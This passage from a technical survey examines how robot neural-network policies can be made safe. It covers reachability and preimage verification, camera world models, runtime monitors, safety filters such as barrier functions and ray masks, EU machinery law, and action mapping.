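| New joint method (linear bounds) | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| The same, with the starting set cut into 16 parts | 0.263 | 34 |

The new method gives looser bounds on a single set, but it is fast enough to split the starting set and still beat the unsplit earlier method on both time and error. It also analyzed 1.2 seconds of flight in 0.11 seconds for a quadrotor model with six state variables, bounded noise and a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Analyzing a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables took about 25 seconds. These results were encouraging, but the equations of motion were linear or close to it, the networks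 were tiny, and the policies received numerical measurements instead of pictures.

Everett and colleagues suggested bounding several steps at once so that errors would accumulate less. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, take this approach for nonlinear motion. Their software runs a single branch-and-bound search over the network and the equations of motion, both splitting the policy's ReLUs and refining its enclosure of the motion. This preserves the relation between one step and the next. They report significant improvements but write that the best solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

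### From an unsafe action back to its causes

The calculation can also start from an unsafe action and find its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. On the verification view, only the inputs in that set that fall inside the operating domain matter. In the two-unit example, only inputs of 0.5 or more, within the range 0 to 2, give an action of at least 0.5. If the sensor never reads above 0.4, the policy can't take such an action in use.

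Working backwards from a network's output to its inputs is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. A ReLU that outputs zero, for example, could have received zero or any negative number, so there are infinitely many candidates. According to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), computing the exact preimage takes time exponential in the number of neurons.

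Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, therefore enclose the preimage in a simple shape. Their algorithm, INVPROP, finds how far the preimage extends in each of several directions. To find its left edge in the example, one would minimize x over all inputs with u(x) ≥ 0.5. INVPROP turns this condition into a penalty and minimizes

x + γ(0.5 − u(x))

over the whole box from 0 to 2, where γ is zero or positive. For any input that meets the condition, the penalty is zero or negative, so the minimum can't lie to the right of the true edge. With γ = 0, the minimum is 0, which only repeats the boundary of the box. With γ = 1, it is 0.5, the true edge. In a larger network, INVPROP combines this penalty with linear bounds and adjusts γ to get the tightest result. It also uses the condition on the output to narrow the possible values of the hidden neurons,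 which earlier fast methods could not do.

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator with an obstacle, computing the set of states from which the policy would drive the system into the obstacle ten steps later. The computed set had 1.46 times the volume of the true one, as estimated from a million samples, and took 18 seconds. The best earlier method took 43 seconds and gave a set about 4,000 times too large. On a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP's set was more than 250 times smaller than the earlier method's best, and took 214 seconds instead of 662. But the computation needed to tighten the bounds on every hidden layer grows with the square of the network's depth, and Kotha and colleagues expect difficulty with complicated shapes in high dimensions.

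An outer enclosure like this rules out an action if it doesn't overlap the operating domain. An overlap doesn't prove that an input in the domain causes the action, because the overlap may contain only harmless inputs. Proving that a whole region of inputs is unsafe requires an inner approximation, which contains only inputs that lead to the unsafe output. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both kinds of approximation within a box of inputs. Methods with proofs scale poorly, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees instead.

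A verifier can also combine forward and backward analysis. FABRIC computes the states a robot may reach from its starting set after most of the steps, then the states from which it may enter the unsafe region in the remaining steps. If these two sets don't overlap, and none of the forward sets touches the unsafe region, the robot is safe. Akinwande and colleagues applied this to a simplified car with four state variables, using 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. For their medium-sized policy, proving that the car avoids unsafe states took 260 seconds, compared with 1,158 for forward analysis alone. The forward analysis also proves in that time that the car reaches its goal. FABRIC needs another 261 seconds to prove this, so it saves about half the time overall. On a simple cart problem, the backward steps took more time than they saved.

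### Describing what a camera can see

A box describes joint angles well because each angle has limits, but it describes camera images badly because it includes many unrealistic images and excludes some ordinary ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that OpenVLA takes, contains 150,528 numbers. If the lights in a room become 5 per cent brighter, nearly all the pixels brighten together. A box that lets every pixel vary independently by up to 5 per cent contains the brighter image, but it also contains every faint speckle pattern within that range, and a camera will almost never record most of them. The same box excludes an ordinary image in which someone has moved a cup by ten centimetres.

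Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small neural network that generates the image from the physical state and a few quantities such as the lighting, each within an interval. The only possible images are those the network can generate from these inputs, so the verifier only has to handle a box with a few dimensions.

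They tested it on simulated emergency braking, where a car has to stop before an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another outputs a braking command 20 times a second. Suppose the car is 20 to 20.5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 to 10.2 metres per second. The software bounds the images the camera model can produce for these states, then the distances the first network can estimate from them, then the braking commands. If the commands lie between 0.4 and 0.6 of full braking, the benchmark's equations put the car between 19.49 and 20 metres away after one step, at 9.71 to 9.97 metres per second. The software then repeats the calculation from those ranges.

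Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They first simulated many samples from each cell to look for crashes, then tried to prove that the cells where they found none were safe. For comparison, they ran their verifier on a grayscale camera model from Cai, Fan and Bak (2025). This model generates images and varies them using random numbers that have no direct physical meaning.

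| Camera model | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grayscale generator | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale generator | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all of the 1,825 undecided cells are ones the software had not yet analyzed. On the grayscale problem, backward analysis proved 3,774 cells that forward analysis and splitting had left open, more than half of all the cells proved. A failure in a cell doesn't always mean the policy is bad. Even at full braking, the model car needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and no policy can stop it in time if it starts closer than that.

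This is strong evidence that verification can cover a policy's response to pictures when the scene is simple and the physical state consists of two numbers. However, the proof concerns a car that sees through the camera model. On simulated test frames, the colour model scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1, while the earlier colour generator scored 0.49. That is a large improvement, but the remaining gap could hide an image that makes the car brake too late. The paper acknowledges that no formal guarantee links its model to a real camera. It also replaces the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one because attention is harder to verify.

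The camera model can also err in the other direction, by including impossible observations that the method was meant to exclude. The analysis lets the physical inputs change freely at every step, so it covers cases in which the lighting jumps 20 times a second. If the car is safe under such flicker, it is also safe under steady light, but a failure that occurs only because of the flicker is unlikely to happen in practice.

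*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) saves computation by checking a random sample of starting states and giving a statistical bound for the rest. For each sampled state, it still covers every setting of the image generator's environment variables. The result again depends on how well the generator represents the camera.

### Who decides what the robot can meet

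A proof over an operating domain can't show that the domain is the right one. FABRIC assumes that its domain contains every state its users expect the robot to stay in. Part of this assumption is testable. If the forward sets from the starting states never leave the domain, the robot won't leave it either, as long as the assumed starting states, equations of motion and limits on disturbances are correct.

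The claims about the surroundings are the hardest to check. An engineer can measure a joint's friction but cannot calculate whether a child will walk past the bench or sunlight will fall on the lens. Someone has to decide whether such events belong in the domain. If the developer decides alone, they have an incentive to leave out difficult cases, because removing inputs can only make the proof easier. In the two-unit example, a developer who wants to prove that u stays below 0.5 could declare that x never exceeds 0.4. Having an independent reviewer seems the natural remedy.

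Physical descriptions would make such a review easier. A reviewer can compare a stated range of light levels with measurements from the workplace, but a range for an image generator's random numbers doesn't correspond to any clear set of conditions. This is perhaps the best argument for Akinwande and colleagues' approach, which is also fast.

Deliberate attacks make the domain even harder to choose. Someone can print a picture that would never arise by accident and hold it up to the robot's camera. If the robot works among people who might want to misuse it, the domain has to include whatever they can put in front of its sensors, not only the inputs that are common in normal use. Such a domain may come much closer to giving an attacker the freedom assumed in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem.

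### When the robot leaves the domain

A verified policy has no guarantee outside the domain on which it was verified. With the cancelling layer, for example, a sensor fault that raises a reading from 10 to 12.8 triggers the dangerous command.

The usual reply is to add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys several designs. Some flag behaviour associated with states unlike the training data. Others use a learned model of the robot's motion to predict upcoming states and check them for known failures. Researchers have used such monitors on real robots with one or two arms. Monitors can handle far more complex systems than proofs can, but they usually rely on a heuristic definition of failure, and Manganaris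 and colleagues consider more precise notions of correctness an open problem.

A monitor can also strengthen the proof. If it stops the policy whenever an input falls outside some set, the developer only has to verify the policy over that set. The monitor checks at every step that the robot is inside its domain, so the proof no longer has to assume this. This answers the original objection only if the monitor is reliable and the verifier can describe the set of inputs the monitor accepts.

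Many monitors are themselves neural networks, and Kotha and colleagues point out that attackers can fool many detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They used INVPROP to compute a set containing every input that one small detector accepts as familiar. With the input space divided into four parts, this took 12 seconds and gave a set 1.14 times as large as the true one. The result is a proof of concept, because the detector took only two numbers as input and a camera image contains far more.

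An alarm also has to come while the robot can still respond safely. If the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its monitor first detects unfamiliar images 15 metres from the obstacle, even full braking won't stop the car in time.

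## The case for limits enforced outside the trained weights

A monitor that only raises an alarm may raise it too late, as it did for the car 15 metres from its obstacle. Supporters of the third view therefore make the more pessimistic assumption that the network might output any command at any moment. They put a safety filter between the network and the motors to keep bad commands caused by unforeseen images from becoming bad movements.

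People who favor external limits already assume what Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem proves, so the theorem is not an objection to their view. They also don't need to describe every image the policy might receive from the camera. But the filter must determine which commands are safe at each moment, which requires a model of the robot's motion and measurements of its surroundings. Most objections concern the model and the measurements.

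### Which actions are safe

The *safe action set* contains the actions that, in the current state, break no constraint and leave the robot a safe way to continue. The second condition is needed because a robot that is touching nothing may already be moving too fast to avoid a collision. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) includes the same condition in its definition of a feasible action. Fixed command limits, such as those built into many action heads, can't express this condition because they are the same in every state.

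*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines safe actions recursively. The software verifies an action as safe if every state the action could lead to is allowed and also has a verified safe action. A robot that starts in a state with a verified safe action can therefore keep taking such actions for as long as the task lasts.

The software usually over-approximates the set of possible next states, so it may reject some safe actions. A tighter approximation leaves the robot more freedom.

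### Replacing, projecting and rescaling

Suppose a policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, which set a gripper's speed in two directions across a table. In the present state, the safe commands form a disc of radius 0.5 around zero. The disc has an area of about 0.79 and the square of possible commands has an area of 4, so about 80 per cent of the square is unsafe.

*Replacement* swaps an unsafe command for a safe one that needn't resemble it, such as a stop command or a random point in the disc. *Projection* picks the safe command nearest to the original. *Rescaling* shrinks the whole box onto the disc, so it changes safe commands as well as unsafe ones. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, do this with a "ray mask":

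safe command = c + (distance to the disc's edge / distance to the box's edge) × (command − c)

Here c is the centre of the safe set, and both distances run from c in the direction of the command. For the command (0.8, 0.6), the ray from c leaves the disc at a distance of 0.5 and the box at 1.25, at the point (1, 0.75). The ratio is 0.4, so the command becomes (0.32, 0.24).

| Policy's command | Replacement with a stop | Projection | Rescaling |
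| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.15) | (0.2, 0.15) | (0.2, 0.15) | (0.08, 0.06) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.32, 0.24) |
| (1, 0.75) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |

If a policy in training tries commands evenly across the box, projection sends about 80 per cent of them to the disc's edge. It turns both (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0.75) into (0.4, 0.3), so both earn the same reward, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for preferring either. Theile and colleagues point out that methods relying on the probability density of actions must be adjusted for this concentration at the edge. They also warn that the nearest safe command may perform badly. For example, if an obstacle blocks the direct path, it may be a slow approach to the obstacle when the task requires a detour.

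Rescaling spreads the same commands over the whole disc. Their density is constant from the centre to the edge in any one direction, but twice as high along the diagonals as along the axes because the corners of the box are farther away. Every change in the policy's output changes the movement, which preserves the learning signal. Stolz and colleagues also prove that the ray mask leaves the usual formula for the policy's gradient unchanged, so a standard training algorithm can use it directly.

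However, rescaling also changes commands that were already safe. A policy trained with the mask can learn to compensate. If the mask were added after training, the robot would move at 40 per cent of the intended speed in this direction, and the percentage would change with the state. Replacement and projection are therefore easier to add to a large pretrained policy.

All three methods keep every safe action available. If the policy covers the whole box, its filtered output covers the whole disc, because replacement and projection leave safe commands unchanged and rescaling maps the box one-to-one onto the disc. Someone who controls the observations can therefore still choose any action in the disc, so the disc should contain no harmful actions.

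### What happens to learning

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone at a fixed point. The drone moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Random disturbances push it, but their size stays within known limits. The software first computes a set of states in which some action can always keep the drone inside the set. During training, it checks whether each proposed action could take the drone out of that set.

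The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten random starts for each. The filtered drones never broke the safety constraints, while the unfiltered ones still broke them after training had converged. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did noticeably worse than replacement when the algorithm learned from the policy's original actions without any penalty. Subtracting a penalty from the reward at each intervention raised both methods' reward above the average for the unfiltered policies on this drone.

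Rescaling did less well, but this early version required the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the action space. Stolz and colleagues removed that restriction. Their ray mask works for any convex safe set, meaning one without dents or gaps, if software can compute its centre and edge. They also tried a *generator mask*, in which the policy chooses how far to move along several fixed directions, and the sum of these movements always lies in the safe set. Their comparison gives the average return over each task, where higher is better:

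| Task | Allowed share of actions | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Stabilize a drone in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Stabilize a drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Two-legged walking with a power limit | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

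The masks clearly beat replacement at reaching the goal and at walking, but not at flying the drones. The walking results varied widely between runs. The simulation ends a walk as soon as the policy exceeds the power limit, which explains the near-zero score without a mask. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit in the walking task, the ordinary policy almost always used forbidden actions but did only slightly better than the ray mask.

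The comparison doesn't include projection, so the evidence for projection's weak learning signal comes mainly from the earlier drone experiment. The masks also increased computation time on the walking task, by a factor of 2.7 for the ray mask and 1.6 for the generator mask. A third method, which cuts the unsafe part out of the policy's probability distribution, was about 170 times slower than ordinary training, so the walking comparison omits it.

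The convexity requirement is a serious limitation for robots. If a post stands directly ahead, a robot may be able to pass safely on either side but not go straight. The safe set then has two separate pieces, and its centre may be a command that steers the robot into the post. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't cover such cases.

### From commands to positions

If someone can choose the robot's observations and the policy can output every command in the command box, the robot can reach any state that its dynamics allow under those commands, regardless of the policy's weights. For example, a robot that moves along a line and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction can travel at most 0.25 metres from rest in half a second, and 1 metre in a full second. Franka's base joint can likewise turn at most 0.97 radians in half a second.

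These limits hold even if the policy can produce only part of the command box, because having fewer commands can't take the robot farther. Surjectivity only ensures that someone using the right observations could drive the robot all the way to the limits. The argument for a filter therefore holds even if the surjectivity theorem doesn't apply to real policies.

In the previous section, allowing every command made a stable robot look unstable. That robot moves from x to x − 0.5u at each step. Even without a better analysis of the network, a filter can keep the robot safe by accepting a command only if x − 0.5u lies between −1 and 1. A robot that starts in this interval then never leaves it, whatever the policy does. The original policy, u = x, always moves the robot to 0.5x, so the filter never rejects its commands.

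That robot has no momentum. A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance of

v²/(2b)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared stops in half a second and covers 0.25 metres. The filter must therefore apply full braking by the time the robot is 0.25 metres from an obstacle.

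A filter that checks commands at intervals has to act sooner than one that checks continuously. Suppose it checks 20 times a second, the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, and the policy commands an acceleration u. The filter must calculate whether the robot could still stop safely after obeying the command for 0.05 seconds. By then the robot has travelled 0.05 + 0.00125u metres and is moving at 1 + 0.05u metres per second. The command is safe if the distance travelled plus the stopping distance from the new speed is no more than the distance available.

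| Distance to the obstacle | Safe accelerations at 1 metre per second |
| --- | --- |
| 0.355 metres or more | −2 to 2 |
| 0.30 metres | −2 to 0 |
| 0.25 metres | −2 only |
| Less than 0.25 metres | none |

People make the problem harder because they move. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres while it stops, so the filter has to start braking when the gap is 1.05 metres. Even then, the person can walk into the stationary robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that developers often weaken their safety requirement for this reason, by excluding collisions that people cause and the robot can't avoid.

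Stopping isn't safe for every robot. A humanoid that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a drone that cuts its motors drops. For such machines, some filters search at every step for a short sequence of commands that ends in a set of states where a known controller can hold the robot indefinitely. They change the policy's command as little as possible while ensuring that such a sequence exists. If the search fails, the filter uses the last sequence it found.

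### Barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi sets

The braking rule is a special case of two general methods. A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge h can't fall any further.

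For the braking robot, let h = d − v²/4, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/2. With α(h) = 5h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 10h/v − 2

At 1 metre per second, this allows every command at 0.65 metres and forbids speeding up at 0.45 metres. It requires braking of at least 1 metre per second squared at 0.35 metres and full braking at 0.25 metres. The robot slows earlier and more gently than under the bare braking rule.

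This condition is linear in the command u, as it is for any robot whose motion responds linearly to its commands. The filter can therefore find the nearest allowed command by solving a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

Finding a suitable h is harder. The plain distance, h = d, doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, which the robot can't alter instantly. Once the robot is moving too fast and is too close, no command meets the condition. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make a barrier function especially hard to find.

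*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set directly. For each state, it finds how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it acts as well as possible under the worst possible disturbances. The state is safe if this distance is positive. For the braking robot, the distance is again d − v²/4. If a slope or a push could reduce its braking by 0.5 metres per second squared, the distance becomes d − v²/3, and the robot has to start braking 0.33 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.25.

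Software usually computes these distances on a grid of states, starting with the current distance to the obstacle at each grid point. It replaces each value with the smaller of that distance and the largest value the robot can secure one step later, and repeats this until the values stop changing. A filter can let the policy act freely inside the resulting safe set and take over at its edge.

The method handles obstacles of any shape, but Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking robot needs 10,000 points. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so it would need 10²⁸ points. Filters for arms therefore usually rely on barrier functions or simplified models.

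Either method can fail if its model of the robot is wrong. Suppose a wet floor reduces the available braking from 2 to 1 metre per second squared. The robot now needs 0.5 metres to stop, but the filter still starts braking at 0.25 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle at 0.71 metres per second. An arm carrying an unexpectedly heavy object has the same problem. The guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues describe holds only if the model covers everything the real robot might do, including under the worst disturbances. A cautious developer can assume the weakest plausible braking, but then the robot slows down early on dry floors too. Still, an engineer can measure a robot's braking on a test track, which is far easier than checking how a large network responds to every possible image.

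### Safety filters on large policies

Most methods with proofs come from work on small systems or from other fields. Of the 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning that Krasowski and colleagues found, only three concerned robot manipulation. Researchers have recently begun to apply similar filters to VLAs.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a safety filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, without retraining it. While the robot works, the filter uses perception data to compute a smooth barrier function that is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive in free space. A quadratic program then adjusts the model's commands to keep the whole arm and anything it holds away from obstacles.

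Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles. The policy avoided collisions 23.1 per cent of the time without the filter and 91.2 per cent with it. The filter also raised the task completion rate. They then ran it in real time on a Franka arm among moving obstacles, with people interfering.

The improvement in task success is a good answer to the objection that filters make robots less useful. *VLSA* (2025) reports a similar result. Its filter, AEGIS, replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies a single linear constraint, and leaves safe commands unchanged. Robots with AEGIS finished tasks in fewer steps than those with the other methods tested, partly because the arm didn't get stuck on obstacles. But both experiments deliberately put obstacles in the way, so the unfiltered policies had a lot of room for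 improvement. A filter may only slow down a policy that rarely causes collisions.

Collision rates alone can also make a filter look better than it is, since an arm that stays still won't hit anything. The main measure in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) is therefore the share of attempts that complete the task without touching any obstacle.

Cutting the collision rate to nearly 9 per cent is a great improvement, but it does not guarantee safety. With an accurate model, a complete map of the obstacles and a fast enough check, a barrier-function filter should prevent every collision with a stationary object. Perception errors probably caused some of the remaining collisions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive the exact positions of obstacles with filters that work from images and written instructions. Both kinds reduced collisions,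 but collision rates remained high on a grabbing task and a wiping task when the filter relied on images.

A deliberate attack makes this dependence more dangerous. If a printed picture makes an obstacle 0.25 metres away seem 0.45 metres away, the braking filter will brake too late. When the filter and the policy share a camera, one picture might both trigger the dangerous command and hide the danger from the filter. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* is even more closely tied to the policy, because it takes information from one of the policy's attention layers. This saves computation, but an image that misleads the policy could mislead the filter too.

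Separate sensors would reduce this risk. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a person without using the policy's camera, and limits on joint angles and speeds need only the sensors inside the joints. No picture can falsify the joint readings, so these limits are probably the most secure part of a filter, but they don't account for where people are.

Some harms can't be described geometrically. A robot can pour water into a power socket or hand a child a knife without touching an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or leaving the safe action set. The language-conditioned filters address part of this problem by enforcing written rules about the order of actions as well as rules about collisions. But these filters are trained networks, so if they become the main safeguard, safety again depends on trained weights.

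### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make part of this view law from 20 January 2027. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not cause it to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

In July 2026, the European Union amended the regulation through its Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI systems, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment doesn't change the rule on task and movement space or its start date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, confirms the January date and notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full.

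Two of the regulation's other rules support using a separate safety filter, although the regulation doesn't require one. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, so a safety case that considers only ordinary camera images is hard to defend. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A fixed filter outside the weights fits this rule well. A filter that learns may face stricter scrutiny, because the European Union prescribes special conformity procedures for self-evolving safety components.

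A manufacturer can define a movement space with the geometric constraints described above, but a task space is harder to define. Keeping an arm inside a box doesn't stop it from doing the wrong task there. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation only requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

The rule is less clear about which robots it covers. The regulation exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, and its list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning after its sale seems to qualify. But many robots will run a policy whose weights stay fixed after training, and one could argue from the text that their behaviour doesn't evolve.

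## The case for policies that can produce every feasible action

A safety filter can block bad commands, but it can't supply a good one that the policy is unable to output. Suppose an arm's gripper gets caught under a shelf, and the only way out is a short backward movement that no demonstrator made. If the policy can't output that movement, the arm will stay stuck, even if the filter keeps it from damaging the shelf.

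If a policy cannot produce some actions, the robot also cannot learn their value by trial and error. And if a person or a planning program steers the robot through the policy's inputs, but no input produces the right movement, the developer has to retrain the weights to correct the robot.

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem concerns whether every action has some observation that produces it. That isn't enough for a stuck arm, which can't choose its observation and needs every feasible action to be available under the current one. The policy therefore needs a second input, a *latent command*, which is a list of numbers that selects one of the actions possible in the present state.

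### Learning feasibility before the task

Theile and colleagues divide learning into two stages and call the method *action mapping*. It starts from a feasibility model, a program that checks whether an action is feasible in a given state. In the first stage, this model trains a network called the feasibility policy, which turns a state and a latent command z into an action. Ideally, its outputs over all values of z are exactly the feasible actions. In the second stage, another network, the objective policy, learns which z to choose for a task:

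action = feasibility policy(state, z), with z = objective policy(state)

The first stage needs no experience with the robot, and a developer can reuse its result for any task with the same constraints.

Because the feasibility policy has no task, it shouldn't favour any feasible action over another. Theile and colleagues therefore train it towards a uniform distribution. If V is the volume of the feasible set, the target density p is 1/V for every feasible action and zero for the rest. The policy's own density q describes the actions it outputs when z is drawn evenly from the latent space. Training tries to make q match p, and the result depends on how one measures the mismatch. Theile and colleagues compared three measures, two of them versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

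forward KL = ∫ p log(p/q)

reverse KL = ∫ q log(q/p)

Jensen-Shannon = ½ ∫ p log(2p/(p + q)) + ½ ∫ q log(2q/(p + q))

In the earlier example of a robot with a post straight ahead, suppose the steering command lies between −1 and 1 and is safe below −0.4 or above 0.4. The table compares two imperfect policies.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers the right-hand piece evenly, never goes left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
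| Covers both pieces evenly, but steers into the post 1% of the time | 0.01 | infinite | 0.003 |

Forward KL gives an unlimited penalty for feasible actions the policy misses and a very small one for a few infeasible actions, while reverse KL does the opposite. Jensen-Shannon gives a finite penalty for both errors. In practice the software smooths its density estimates, which keeps all the penalties finite, but the tendencies remain. When the feasible set consisted of three random circles, policies trained with reverse KL tended to concentrate their actions in one of them. Policies trained with the other two measures spread actions over all three, and Jensen-Shannon led to fewer actions outside the circles than forward KL.

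The software can't calculate q exactly, so it estimates q for each state by generating 128 or 256 actions from random latent commands, placing a small bell curve on each, and averaging the curves. It then shifts the actions slightly at random, which helps it find feasible actions just beyond those the policy already produces, and runs the feasibility model on the shifted versions. Finally, it adjusts the weights to move the policy's outputs towards feasible actions that are too rare, and away from actions that are infeasible or too common.

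### Paths, grasps and a simulated arm

In one test, a policy generated curved paths through a field of obstacles, with four numbers describing each path. A path was feasible if it missed the obstacles, had a length within set limits and did not bend too sharply. On two maps that the policy had not seen in training, 254 of its 256 paths were feasible, and they included paths from every separate group of feasible paths. On a third map, with four small groups far apart, it again found every group but produced more infeasible paths.

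The grasping test was harder because the policy had to work from a 128 by 128 pixel image. It chose the position and angle of a two-fingered gripper above a simulated object. A second network learned to predict whether a grasp would succeed, and the policy matched its output to those predictions. Training used four shapes, including an H with five separate groups of successful grasps, and the test added a box. Theile and colleagues also tried a maximum-entropy method, which rewards both success and variety, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which imitates known successful grasps.

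| Training method | Successful grasps, all five shapes | Successful grasps, unseen box | Share of actions in the rarest group, H shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen-Shannon | 89.5% | 70.4% | 9.7% |
| Forward KL | 85.0% | 62.9% | 9.3% |
| Reverse KL | 82.3% | 48.4% | 5.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 85.6% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| GAN | 66.0% | 22.4% | 1.7% |

On the H, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded slightly more often than the Jensen-Shannon policy (95.8 against 93.9 per cent), although it used one group of grasps almost exclusively. The Jensen-Shannon policy was slightly ahead on the other three training shapes, so coverage reduced accuracy little or not at all on familiar objects. Coverage seems to help on unfamiliar objects, but a single new shape is weak evidence. The simulator also judged each grasp from the outline of the object between the fingers, without simulating contact forces.

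These tests covered only the first stage. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) added the second stage and compared action mapping with projection (described in the previous section). On a simulated seven-joint arm among up to 20 spherical obstacles, action mapping ended with slightly higher reward and fewer violations than projection. It took 1.45 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, compared with 7.17 for projection.

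The advantage was larger for a simulated aircraft that had to collect targets without stopping or turning sharply. With ordinary reinforcement learning, every flight ended in a violation. Projection did better, and action mapping did better still. One reason is that feasible actions far apart in the action space can have neighbouring latent commands. A learner can therefore try both ways round an obstacle by varying the latent command z a little, without having to jump across the obstacle as it would if it varied the action itself.

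The aircraft's feasibility model checked 64 points along each path. When it checked only four, action mapping was barely better than ordinary learning, so the method depends heavily on the feasibility model. Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues have since used action mapping to plan energy-saving survey flights around no-fly zones (*Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

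### Maps that lose no actions

Action mapping has to learn its coverage. Another approach guarantees coverage by design, with a map from latent commands to actions that has an inverse. A simple layer of this kind turns two latent numbers into two action numbers:

a₁ = z₁

a₂ = m(z₁) + k(z₁) × z₂

Here m and k are neural networks, which can also take the robot's state as input, and k is always positive. For any desired action (a₁, a₂), setting z₁ = a₁ and z₂ = (a₂ − m(a₁))/k(a₁) produces it, whatever m and k have learned. A stack of such layers, with the two numbers swapping roles between layers, is called a *normalizing flow*.

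This property is useful in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a low-level network learns general movement skills and a higher-level learner sends it latent commands. If the low-level map is invertible and its range is the whole action space, the higher level can override any behaviour the lower level has learned. Surjectivity alone would be enough, but invertibility makes it easy to guarantee and also lets developers compute the exact probability of each action. A *learned behavioural prior* uses the same kind of map, trained on recorded behaviour so that typical random latent commands already produce sensible movements. A second learner then chooses the commands for a new task.

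The control may be hard to use in practice. Suppose the prior has learned a = 0.1 + 0.05z in some state. About 95 per cent of draws from a standard normal distribution fall between −2 and 2, and these values of z give joint commands between 0 and 0.2 radians. The dangerous command of 2.8 radians requires z = 54. A learner that explores with random draws will almost certainly never try it, but someone who can set z directly could still choose it.

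*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that normalizing flows also perform poorly in robotic control, where diffusion policies have done much better. But a diffusion policy isn't guaranteed to be invertible, so a learner that chooses the policy's starting noise may be unable to produce some actions.

### Staying close to the data

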